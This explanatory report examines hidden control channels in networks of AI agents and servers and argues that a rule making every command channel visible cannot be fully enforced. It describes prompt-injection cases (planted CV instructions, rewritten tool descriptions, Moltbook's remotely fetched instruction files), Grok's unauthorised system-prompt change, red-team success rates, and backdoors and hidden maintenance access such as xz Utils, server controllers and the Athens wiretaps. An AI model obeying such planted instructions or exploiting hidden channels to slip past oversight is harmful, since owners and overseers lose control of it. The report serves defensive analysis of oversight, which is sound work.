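# Hidden control channels in networks of AI systems, and why a rule that every command channel be visible is hard to enforce

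## Nodes, operators and the rule under test

Organisations have begun to run AI systems in groups, in which several models on several machines hand work to one another, call outside software and report to people. Some commands reach such a network by routes the owner set up on purpose, such as a page where staff type requests. Others can come through hidden control channels, which are routes that the owner has forgotten or never knew about, or that someone has deliberately hidden from the owner. The obvious remedy is a rule that every channel through which anyone can command the network must be visible to whoever is responsible for overseeing it.

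There is a serious argument that nobody can fully enforce the rule, at least in a network of AI agents, even though it sounds modest and governments already ask for logs and registers of AI systems that go some way towards it. The argument has six premises, and whether it works depends a good deal on what the words in the rule mean.

### Machines, agents and those who direct them

A *node* is one machine or one running AI system that takes part in a network. A server is a node, and so is each AI system running on it. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a unit inside a neural network, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, do in their glossary.)

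An AI system is built around a model, whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Copying the weights therefore copies the behaviour. Products that look separate often share a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Twelve agents may therefore be twelve nodes that share one set of weights.

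An *AI agent* does not only answer questions but also acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. A bad instruction may therefore lead it to delete something, whereas a chatbot would only produce bad text. Researchers have no agreed definition. Staufer and colleagues do not pick one and instead look for four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, interaction with an environment, and generality. In practice they require, among other things, that the system can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and can write to a computer as well as read from it. Write access matters most for control. Bengio and colleagues add that agents may delegate tasks to other agents, so an agent can issue commands as well as receive them.

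An *operator* is any person, organisation or agent able to direct what a node does, with or without permission. An intruder with a stolen password is therefore an operator. AI companies use the word more narrowly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values and conduct that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models, uses "operators" to mean those who build on Anthropic's platform. They are one group among the model's "principals", the people and organisations whose instructions it should give weight to. A model's principals may differ from those it will in fact obey, who are its operators in this report's sense.

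Most agents start work with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's input and that the user usually does not see. Many of these instructions are routine. For example, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an instruction to leave out bullet points and bold type when a user asks for that, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Anthropic publishes these prompts, according to the same article, while other labs keep theirs private.

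The last role is the *overseer*, who under the rule must be able to see the command channels. The overseer could be the network's owner, an outside auditor or a regulator.

### The traffic and the systems that manage it

Engineers use the term "planes" to distinguish the systems that carry a network's traffic from those that manage the equipment carrying it. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), a set of definitions from the Internet Research Task Force, describes a forwarding plane, also known as the data plane, which passes on, drops or changes packets of data. The control plane decides how devices should forward packets and sends them those decisions. The management plane monitors, configures and maintains the devices. In a postal service, these would be the letters on their way, the office that plans the delivery rounds, and the staff with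 keys to the sorting hall.

An overseer who watches only the messages between agents, or only what the operating system does, can miss a command channel built into the server. One example is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside a server that lets administrators control the machine remotely. It runs apart from the operating system, and CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted in an alert that it works even when the system is shut down.

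### Four servers, twelve agents

In a small example network, a company owns four servers and runs three AI agents on each to handle orders, invoices and customers' questions. The four servers and twelve agents make sixteen nodes. How many routes could someone use to try to command one of them?

Each server has three management routes: the baseboard management controller, the remote login that administrators use to reach the operating system, and the supplier's update service. Four servers therefore have 12 management routes.

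The agents also read messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, sorts a model's inputs by source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the people using it, and tool messages from programs the model has called, such as a web browser. (What people usually call a system prompt may be a system message or a developer message in this scheme.) Twelve agents with four inputs each have 48 inputs in total. These categories follow the October 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision on August 18, 2026, but the main changes they describe concern other matters.

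The agents can also instruct one another. Each of the twelve could send messages to any of the other eleven. An agent that gives orders to another need not take orders from it, so each direction counts separately, giving 12 × 11 = 132 directed pairs. In 24 of these pairs, both agents are on the same server, so their messages need not cross the network. The total is 12 + 48 + 132 = 192.

The figure of 192 counts places to look for command channels, not confirmed channels. Many pairs may be idle. For example, if one agent coordinates the other eleven and they talk to nobody else, only 22 directed pairs are in use. But the count is too low in some respects, because it leaves out links between the servers and allows only one route in each direction between two agents, even if they share a folder, a mailbox and a chat window. It also omits behaviour stored in the weights, which is not a route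 between two points in the ordinary sense.

A network of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) directed pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A thousand agents would have 4,000 inputs and 999,000 directed pairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that software increasingly creates, clones and destroys short-lived agents, so quickly that giving each one lasting credentials becomes unworkable. A list of channels could therefore be out of date within hours.

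### The rule

The *visibility rule* requires every command channel in a network to be visible to the overseer. A *command channel* is any route by which an operator can reliably make a node do something the operator has chosen. A *listed channel* is a command channel that someone has declared to the overseer.

In this form the rule is a test case more than a piece of legislation, but several existing texts come near it. In a companion report on AI agents, Casper and colleagues gather them under two principles, traceable identity and auditability:

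- In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime.
- In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 wants operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. A 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, its interface protocols and its declared capabilities.
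- Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants organisations to track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each.
- In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence treats an understanding of how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to agents as a condition for getting the benefits of them.

All of this helps to establish what an agent did, or which agent it was and on whose authority it acted. The visibility rule requires more, because it covers a command channel from the day the channel exists. A log records only events, so a channel that nobody has used yet leaves no trace in it.

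How demanding the rule is turns on three of its words.

Because the rule covers every command channel, a company that has declared 191 of the 192 routes has still broken the rule if the missing route is a command channel. If somebody had a reason for leaving that route out, it may well be the one that matters.

The meaning of "command" determines how much the rule covers. Suppose an agent reads a weather report on a web page and postpones a delivery. The report changed what the agent did, but nobody used it to get that result. If someone plants a line in the same page that reliably makes the agent send the delivery elsewhere, the page has become a command channel. The definition depends on the words "reliably" and "chosen", and reliability, at least, is a matter of degree. A route might count only if the node complies nine times in ten, or one time in ten might be enough. For a payment system,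 one in ten seems like enough.

"Visible" is incomplete until someone adds to whom. OpenAI may insert system messages into the input of an application that another company has built. OpenAI knows about them, of course. The developer, by OpenAI's own account, may not know that they exist or what they contain, and the user may be unaware of system and developer messages alike. So the same channel can be in plain view for one overseer and hidden from another. (Whether visibility means knowing that a channel exists, or also being able to read what passes along it, is a further question.)

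### Three ways for a channel to be hidden

A *hidden control channel* is a command channel the overseer does not know about. Such a channel may be innocent or malicious, and the two kinds differ enough to be worth distinguishing.

Some channels are deliberately concealed by someone who has built or found a way in. The usual example is a *backdoor*, a built-in way to gain access or trigger behaviour that bypasses the declared controls. One way to make a backdoor is "tampering", which the glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines as secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour, for instance by inserting hidden code that enables unauthorised control. Someone who wants to give orders unobserved can also use a *covert channel*, a route that carries information although nobody meant it for communication, such as the timing of messages.

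Other command channels are undocumented. An engineer might open a test login while setting up the four servers, forget to close it and move to another job. The login would then be missing from every list, though nobody meant to hide it. Public information about AI agents gives some idea of how large such gaps can be, at least to outsiders. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields in their index. The developers may well have the missing details, but when the researchers wrote to all 30, only four sent substantive comments. The index marks a field "none found" when the researchers found nothing public and "none" when they confirmed that the thing was absent, and a register of command channels would need the same two entries.

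Some channels are documented but unnoticed, because the overseer has not read the description or has read it without seeing what it implies. OpenAI's system messages are presumably in this category for a fair number of developers, since the company has published the fact that it may add them. Baseboard management controllers are probably another case. They are common server components and no secret, yet the technical director of the cybersecurity directorate at the NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that effective defences for them are "frequently overlooked". An owner can know about a controller and still neglect its defences, but some of the neglect probably comes from not having thought about the controller at all.

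A forgotten login breaks the rule as worded just as a backdoor does, but the difference matters a great deal for enforcement. A careful inventory should turn up most forgotten logins, and an overseer who reads the manuals will learn about the channels they describe. Neither step does much against a person who is working to keep a channel secret.

### The argument against full enforcement

The argument runs as follows.

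1. Nobody can tell commands to AI agents from other inputs by their form.
2. Control can exist with no traffic to observe.
3. Commands can travel inside permitted traffic.
4. Audits can show that a channel exists but rarely that none does.
5. Technical remedies rest on parties who themselves hold control.
6. Those parties may have a duty or a motive to hide it.

Therefore nobody can fully enforce a rule that every command channel be visible.

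Applied to the four servers, the argument is that the overseer cannot tell orders from invoices among the 48 inputs by their form. Watching the cables does not reveal control that is already in a machine or in a model's weights, and an approved invoice may also carry hidden orders. An audit that finds no hidden channels does not show that there are none. The chips, software and signatures that might help solve this problem come from companies that can themselves command the machines. Such a company may be required to keep quiet about that, or may profit from doing so.

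These premises vary in how much they claim, so the evidence they need also varies. The premise about form is a general statement, and a single reliable way to distinguish commands from everything else would refute it. The premises about silent control and permitted traffic are only about what can happen. One demonstrated case is enough to establish each, but it doesn't show how often the thing happens or how much an operator could do with it. The premise about audits includes the word "rarely", so the answer may vary with the kind of node being audited. A motive to hide something is not by itself evidence that anyone has hidden it.

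The premises also depend on one another less than the numbering suggests. If audits could prove that no unlisted channel exists, it would hardly matter that commands look like data or can be hidden in invoices. If someone with no control over the network could supply a technical remedy, the motives of chip makers and software vendors would matter much less. The conclusion is about full enforcement. Tax law can't be fully enforced either, but governments still collect taxes, so the argument could be sound and much of the rule still be worth enforcing.

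## Why any input to an AI agent can carry a command

In ordinary software, an overseer can usually recognise a command by its format and its point of entry. A database, for example, accepts commands in SQL, a language with a strict grammar. Careless programmers sometimes mix a customer's typing into those commands, which lets an attacker type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers have known about this flaw, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years, and they can prevent it by writing the command in advance with slots for the customer's details. The database then treats whatever goes into a slot as data, even if it reads like a command.

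Language models have no separate slots for instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces this to how the models work. A model receives text divided into short pieces called tokens and predicts the next token from the ones before it. The owner's instructions and a line from a customer's invoice go through the same calculation.

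An outsider can exploit this by *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in material that a model will read, hoping it will follow them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate's CV includes an instruction to approve it. Blocking known phrases does little good, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. This is the main argument for the premise that nobody can distinguish commands to AI agents from other inputs by their form.

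### Seven inputs to one agent

An agent that handles invoices in the four-server network may receive at least seven kinds of text, and different people can change each one.

| Input | Who can change it | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The owner's staff, the model's developer, an intruder with access to the stored text | Probably, if someone compares the running text with an approved copy; the owner may never see text the developer adds |
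| User message | Anyone with access to the page or an account | Yes, if the owner keeps logs and reads them |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | Only by checking again after approving the tool |
| Retrieved web page | The site's owner and anyone able to post there | Rarely |
| Stored memory | The agent, and so anyone whose words it saves | Rarely, since the notes look like the agent's own |
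| Remotely fetched instruction file | Whoever controls the web address | Only by comparing each download with the last |
| Another agent's message | That agent, and anyone able to command it | The owner may see the message but not who prompted it |

One easily overlooked input is the tool description, the short text that describes what a tool does and how to call it. The model reads it like any other text. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security firm Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that a supplier could rewrite a tool's description after installation and so change how an agent used a different tool that the user had already approved. Approving a tool once therefore doesn't protect a user from later changes to its description.

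Stored memory and messages between agents also obscure where text came from. If an agent copies a line from an invoice into its notes, a week later it will read that line as part of its notes. If the orders agent passes a customer's wording on to the invoices agent, the customer has reached an agent that customers were not supposed to address.

### When an input counts as a command

Wording does not settle whether an input is a command, so the test has to look at effects, as the definition of a command channel already does. X commands Y if X can reliably make Y take an action of X's choosing by changing an input. Y must be very likely to take the action when X sets the input to bring it about, and unlikely to take it when X leaves the input alone. Without the second condition, X would count as commanding actions Y would have taken anyway.

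The weather report that led the agent to postpone a delivery looks more like a command if the owner has told the agent to postpone whenever a certain forecaster predicts a storm. The forecaster could then reliably stop a delivery by publishing a false forecast, so by this definition the forecaster commands the agent in that one respect, even if every forecast so far has been honest. This sounds odd but is probably right, because the owner has handed one decision to an outsider, and anyone who wanted to stop deliveries could try to bribe that outsider.

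A persuasive web page is harder to classify. Suppose a paper supplier praises its paper on its page, and a purchasing agent buys some. If the agent buys only when the price is the lowest on offer, the supplier's power resembles the forecaster's, since it covers one action on terms the owner has set. If the supplier can write the page so that the agent buys at any price, the page is a much more worrying command channel, even if the wording is polite. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the trickery con artists use on people, more than blunt attempts to override instructions. A filter that looked for imperative sentences would miss them.

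An ordinary user request is the easy case. When a customer asks for a refund that the shop's rules allow and the agent issues it, the customer has given a command and is an operator. This is fine because the owner set up the channel and can list it.

This definition is too broad because it counts everyone as an operator, including forecasters, suppliers and customers. A register that named them all would be useless. The definition needs thresholds, which could be based on at least three things: reliability, the range of actions, and authority.

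Reliability depends on how many tries an operator gets. If a planted instruction works one time in a hundred and the tries are independent, an operator who makes 200 tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. So the threshold should apply to the chance of success over all the tries the channel allows, which may be thousands by email.

The forecaster, who can stop a delivery, controls a narrower range of actions than somebody who can make the agent use any tool it has. A rule might reasonably exempt channels that control one trivial action, but it could not exempt every channel with a narrow range, because the single action might be a payment.

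Authority is what the owner has granted. Intruders can use a channel without any authority, so authority can't determine whether a channel exists, but it does help keep the list of channels short. A single entry saying that customers may ask for refunds within the rules covers a million customers. If a customer can get a refund outside the rules, the overseer needs to know, because the entry doesn't cover that power. Overseers still have to judge where to set the thresholds, and different overseers would set them differently.

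### A change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, users noticed that Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, was making false claims about "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that on May 14 someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also admitted that the change had got round its existing review process. According to IT-Online, it promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. As heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out, the company did not explain how an unauthorised person had such access or why nobody noticed at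 first. There had been a similar episode that February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources about misinformation spread by Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

An owner has more control over the system prompt than over any other input, yet nothing in the form of the new instruction set it apart from the approved ones, and the model gave it the same standing. xAI presumably knew that its staff could edit the prompt, so only the way around the review was hidden. The change came to light because Grok raised the subject where it was irrelevant. A change that affected only answers to relevant questions might have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare them with Grok's behaviour, but they still have to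 take xAI's word that Grok is running the published text.

### Instructions fetched on a schedule

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, built by Peter Steinberger, that people connect to their messages, email and files. Moltbook, which became popular in late January 2026, is a social network where such assistants post and comment. An owner signs an assistant up by sending it a link to an instruction file. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key instruction: once at least four hours have passed since the last check, the assistant should fetch another file from Moltbook's website and follow it.

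Other versions check more often. One on ClawHub, a site where people share add-ons for OpenClaw, checks every 30 minutes, which gives it 48 chances a day to receive new orders. ClawHub's automatic review, in *Molt Skills*, flags it as a recurring routine that follows remote instructions without waiting for the user to call on it.

Whoever controls Moltbook's website therefore has a likely command channel to every assistant that runs the routine, from the day of installation, provided the models comply. Willison saw the danger at once and hoped that the site's owner would stay honest and that nobody would break into the site. An assistant's owner who read the file on the first day and found it harmless could not tell from that reading what the file would contain four hours later.

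*Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security firm Wiz found the next day that anyone on the internet could read and alter Moltbook's database. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, and an outsider with a token could post and send messages as that agent. Wiz also edited a live post to confirm that outsiders could do so. It first contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and the last fix came a little over three hours later, at 01:00. An early fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive records, but they could still rewrite posts for more than an hour afterward.

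Wiz demonstrated control over accounts and posts, although 404 Media reported that the flaw would let anyone take control of the agents. To control the assistant on somebody's computer, an outsider would also have needed it to obey a post it had read. Wiz did not report testing that or finding any change to the scheduled instruction file. But thousands of agents were reading the posts with no good way to tell who had written them. Wiz counted only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, and the site could not distinguish an AI agent from a person with a script.

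### Ranking instructions by their source

The main objection to the premise that any input can carry a command is that models can learn which sources to obey. An *instruction hierarchy* is a policy that ranks the sources of a model's input and sets which one the model should follow when they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the order used at OpenAI: system messages, then developer, user and tool messages. Software labels each message with its source, and training teaches the model to take the labels into account.

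Guo and colleagues define the policy exactly. Let *B* be the set of responses still allowed, which starts as every possible response. The model considers each source in turn, from highest rank to lowest. Let *C* be the set of responses that satisfy that source's instructions. If *B* and *C* overlap, *B* shrinks to the overlap, *B* ∩ *C*. If they don't, *B* stays the same and the model ignores that source's instructions. So if a system message forbids revealing a PIN and a user asks for it, the model ignores the user's request.

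Read literally, the formula blocks only instructions that conflict with higher-ranking ones. If an invoice contains a request to send a copy of the accounts to some address, and no higher-ranking message forbids it, the formula does not block the request. An owner worried about hidden control needs the stricter standard used in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), under which a tool's output may inform the model but has no independent authority to instruct it.

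Labels also show which route a message took, which may not reveal who wrote it or who should have power over the agent. In the original scheme that Guo and colleagues describe, tool definitions are part of the system message, so text written by a tool's supplier could get the highest priority. An owner who tells an assistant to fetch a file and follow it gives the user's authority to whoever edits the file, and a model that obeys is following the hierarchy. In Grok's case, the unauthorised instruction was already in the system prompt.

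Even so, training helps a great deal with text from outsiders. Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions while a second model invented new attacks. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, usually offering a $510 bounty for each combination of system and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the model checked its responses for violations, the success rate fell to 7.1%.

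McCauley and colleagues at the security firm HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time when a user contradicted it, but resisted instructions planted in a tool's output only 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 100% of the planted instructions, while a version of Qwen 3 resisted 5.4%. Adding a detailed warning about untrusted tool output to the system prompt raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%, but had hardly any effect on Qwen 3.

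A perfect score on a fixed set of planted instructions does not show that a model's tool outputs are free of hidden command channels, because a real attacker can change tactics after each failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model reports tests against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On a benchmark of previously collected attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. An automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, and had 200 attempts at each, succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. Adding software that inspects incoming text for planted instructions cut this to 18.

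Anthropic points out that these conditions were harsher than most real ones, because real attackers don't know the target system in advance and risk discovery with each attempt. The successful attacks were also unevenly spread across scenarios. About 9% of all attempts worked without the extra software, enough to break every scenario many times if spread evenly, yet nine scenarios were never broken. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did much better. With its reasoning mode on and no extra software, attacks succeeded in only 7 of 40 scenarios, so robustness does not simply rise with general ability. Training on more attacks doesn't guarantee robustness either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

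None of this reliably separates commands from everything else, and neither OpenAI nor David C expects a reliable method soon. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported. Any input to an agent built on a current language model can therefore still carry a command, although good training can make many inputs poor command channels.

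### Limiting what an untrusted input can do

David C prefers to limit what the model can do with ordinary software that no wording can override, rather than rely on the model to tell commands from other text. In one simple version, a model processing someone's text is limited to the powers that person should have. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that strangers may not use.

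The invoices agent, for example, could read invoices and propose payments, while a separate program pays only known suppliers, up to a fixed sum. A planted instruction might still fool the agent, but the channel is smaller by the intervention definition, because the invoice's author can no longer choose among all the agent's actions. At most, they can get a known supplier paid the wrong amount. An overseer could write down that limit without recognising any planted instructions.

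Restricting an agent's tools makes it less useful. People want assistants that read their email and act on it, and Willison noted that OpenClaw's users were connecting it to private email and data even when they had bought a separate computer to contain the damage. Restricting tools also doesn't prevent false statements. An agent that can only write summaries can still write a misleading one, and if another agent or a manager acts on it, whoever wrote the invoice has indirectly caused that action.

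## Hidden access to the machines

A payment limit that no wording can override still runs on a server, and anyone who controls the server can change the limit. An owner who has dealt well with planted instructions may therefore still be exposed to anyone who can reach the machines. The second premise, that control can exist with no traffic to observe, applies here because someone may need only the password to an idle maintenance link to take over a machine.

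Most access of this kind was first built for routine maintenance. Servers crash at night when nobody is in the building, and suppliers have to fix faults in equipment they have already sold.

### Access that maintenance requires

The baseboard management controller lets an administrator revive a crashed server from home. It has its own network address and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device's hardware), according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). Security software on the server mostly monitors what passes through the operating system, but the controller has full access to the machine without going through that system, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. The security software may therefore detect the controller but be unable to identify who is logged in to it.

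Firmware updates raise a similar problem, because a server's start-up firmware runs before the operating system and loads it. If someone has altered that firmware, any check the operating system runs later may depend on information from the altered code. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software a machine is running, is partly a response to this. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that an exploit for a flaw in start-up firmware was in circulation, aimed at servers and data centres.

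Suppliers also install diagnostic programs, which collect data about faults and can often run tests or change settings. Other software can usually detect that such a program is running and sending data. But if the traffic is encrypted and the supplier keeps the code private, the owner can't easily tell what commands the program would accept.

A mobile modem gives a device its own connection through a phone company, so the traffic never crosses the owner's network or its firewall. If the modem is attached to a component other than the device's main computer, software on that computer may not detect the traffic either.

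Support accounts can be hard to see because programmers sometimes write a username and password, or a key, into the program itself, where administrators won't find it in their list of users. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has corrected at least two such cases recently. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA AIStore AuthN Hard-coded Credentials Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) describes one in the company's storage software for AI data, which let outsiders get past the login. The other was in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, a program for managing physical servers. According to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), that flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and was one of 14 that NVIDIA disclosed together in September 2026. Neither report suggests that anyone at NVIDIA meant to keep secret control. Such credentials are often left over from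 development, but anyone who learns them can use them to get in.

### Controllers in AI servers

Strangers can find management controllers that their owners have forgotten. HD Moore, head of the security firm runZero, scanned the internet for these controllers and presented the results in August 2026. TechSpot reported that he found more than 86,000 with management services that anyone could reach, and that 54% of these had at least one critical flaw. As many as 75,000 still had a weakness that dates from 2013. A separate scan of 126,761 controllers inside corporate networks found a critical flaw in nearly 29%. Such totals seem to depend a good deal on method. A week earlier, Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reported another team's count of just over 36,000 exposed controllers with a 13-year-old flaw in the same management protocol.

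A controller can have a flaw that nobody has exploited, but CISA (2025) confirmed real attacks in June 2025, when it added a controller flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Eclypsium, which had disclosed the flaw in March, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first controller flaw in the catalogue. The flaw let an outsider skip the login. The flawed firmware came from one supplier, AMI, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* lists affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. An owner who buys from several manufacturers to spread the risk may therefore end up with the same controller firmware in every server.

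Servers built for AI can have a second controller behind the first. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, concerns NVIDIA systems based on its GB200, GB300 and B300 chips. Someone with administrative access to the baseboard management controller might also gain administrative access to a separate HGX Management Controller, and from there run code or tamper with data. The entry reports no attack. Some of the affected firmware was early; GCVE (2025) lists version 0.6 for the B300 and a development release for the GB300. The count of 12 management routes in the four-server network assumed one controller per server. With a second controller in each server, the network would have 16.

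A register entry may identify a controller correctly but be wrong about who can use it. Ironic, part of the free cloud software OpenStack, sets up physical servers. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed that a user with permission to deploy a server through Ironic could also send raw commands to that server's management controller. One interface for sending such commands was restricted to system administrators, but users could also send them through the deployment steps. A register that named only the administrators as operators would therefore have been wrong.

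### The Vodafone Greece wiretaps

In 2004 intruders used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's network to tap the phones of its customers, including the prime minister. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2007, largely from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

Phone companies have to be able to tap a phone when a court orders it. The Ericsson switches that connected Vodafone's calls used two pieces of software for this. One, inside the switch, copied a call into a second stream and sent the copy to the police. The other, the interception management system, gave staff a form to fill in when a warrant arrived and kept a list of the requests. The company could find any tap that had no warrant by comparing the requests with the taps in operation.

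Vodafone had not bought the management system. When it upgraded its switches in early 2003, the new release still included the tapping software, as a letter from Ericsson explained. The switches could now tap calls, but staff had no screen that would show a tap.

There is no sign that anyone used this ability for the next year and a half. Then, between August 4 and 10, 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed their own software in three switches. The software operated the tapping functions directly and kept its own list of targets where staff would not see it. Copies of the calls went to "shadow" mobile phones. The intruders had registered 14 of these phones since June. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Most people who have studied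 the case assume that the intruders recorded the calls, but no recordings have turned up. In October the intruders installed the software in a fourth switch.

On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their software, and the update interfered with text messages arriving from another phone company. The switch automatically generated a failure report. Vodafone thought the fault odd but fairly harmless and asked Ericsson to investigate. In the copies of its memory that the switch regularly saved, Ericsson's investigators found the list of tapped numbers, and then the program itself, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. Meanwhile, a routine upgrade of one switch had erased the intruders' software there without anyone knowing it had been present.

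Ericsson told Vodafone on March 4, and on March 8 Vodafone's chief executive ordered staff to remove the software. Prevelakis and Spinellis think this was a mistake, because it warned the intruders before the police could trace the shadow phones. Their timeline shows no further calls from the phones after March 4, though, so the intruders may have known already. Vodafone's head of network planning died around this time in an apparent suicide, and investigators never established whether he had any connection with the case. Much of the evidence then disappeared. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, an upgrade in July erased the records of who had logged in, and Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books on schedule. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote, nobody knew who the intruders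 were.

Vodafone ordered Ericsson's interception software after the scandal, but it's not clear that having the management system in 2004 would have been enough to expose the intruders. They kept their targets out of the switch's official list, so staff who compared that list with the warrants might have found nothing wrong. The intruders had also altered some of the reports that staff would have used to check the switch. Ericsson was able to detect them because it examined the memory copies outside the switch, and Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer for the same reason.

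They also point out that a statistical comparison of call records might have shown the shadow phones receiving calls whenever the targets did. The tapping therefore produced traffic that could be observed. The period before August 2004 is better evidence for silent control, because the switches could already tap calls but had not yet done so, and there was no use to record. *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), a commentary on the article, draws attention to logs that engineers keep for reasons other than security. One of these, the report of undelivered texts, did more to expose the intruders than any security measure Vodafone had.

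### A bus with a Romanian SIM card

Ruter runs public transport in and around Oslo, and its fleet includes more than 100 electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. According to Newsday, Ruter tested one of them in August 2025 in Sandvika, outside the city. The test, which Bus-News calls "Lion Cage", used a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter held it in a mine so that the rock would block other signals.

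Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras on the buses had no connection to the internet. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong bus could. Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics, over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card, and this access reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable. Yutong could not drive one remotely, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese-Made Buses Can be Halted Remotely*.

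Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company maintains that it sends updates only with the bus operator's explicit approval, and that these cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. The two companies may be talking partly about different things, since Ruter was describing what the connection could reach and Yutong was describing what it does with the connection. Yutong's answer is strong if the bus itself refuses any update that the local operator has not approved, but if approval is only a procedure that Yutong follows, Yutong still has the access.

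Ruter's results do not show that Yutong has ever stopped or tampered with a bus. Every manufacturer that repairs software remotely needs such a connection, and a test can show what the connection gives access to but not how anyone intends to use it. The dispute over alleged kill switches in AI chips partly concerns the same distinction between access and intent. The comparison between the two buses is also weak evidence about their manufacturers, because the Yutong bus was new and the VDL bus was three years old. A new VDL bus might also accept updates over the air.

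Under the visibility rule, the connection belongs on the register because it can be used to stop a bus, whatever Yutong's intentions. Others may also be able to use it, since experts found flaws in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong. The platform's provider has since addressed the flaws.

Ruter's remedy was fairly easy because the bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside. Ruter can cut that connection, or delay incoming signals long enough to inspect an update before it reaches the bus. It expects this to become harder as manufacturers add driver-assistance systems and connect more of the bus's systems to each other.

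### A login that only one key opens

An overseer who tries to get into a machine may not find its hidden entrance, because the entrance may open only to someone with a secret key. Two versions of xz Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files, were released in early 2024 with a backdoor of this kind. It affected OpenSSH, the program many Linux servers use for remote login, and let the holder of a secret key run commands on the server without logging in. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, used the project's records to establish that the attacker had been active in it from October 2021 until March 2024.

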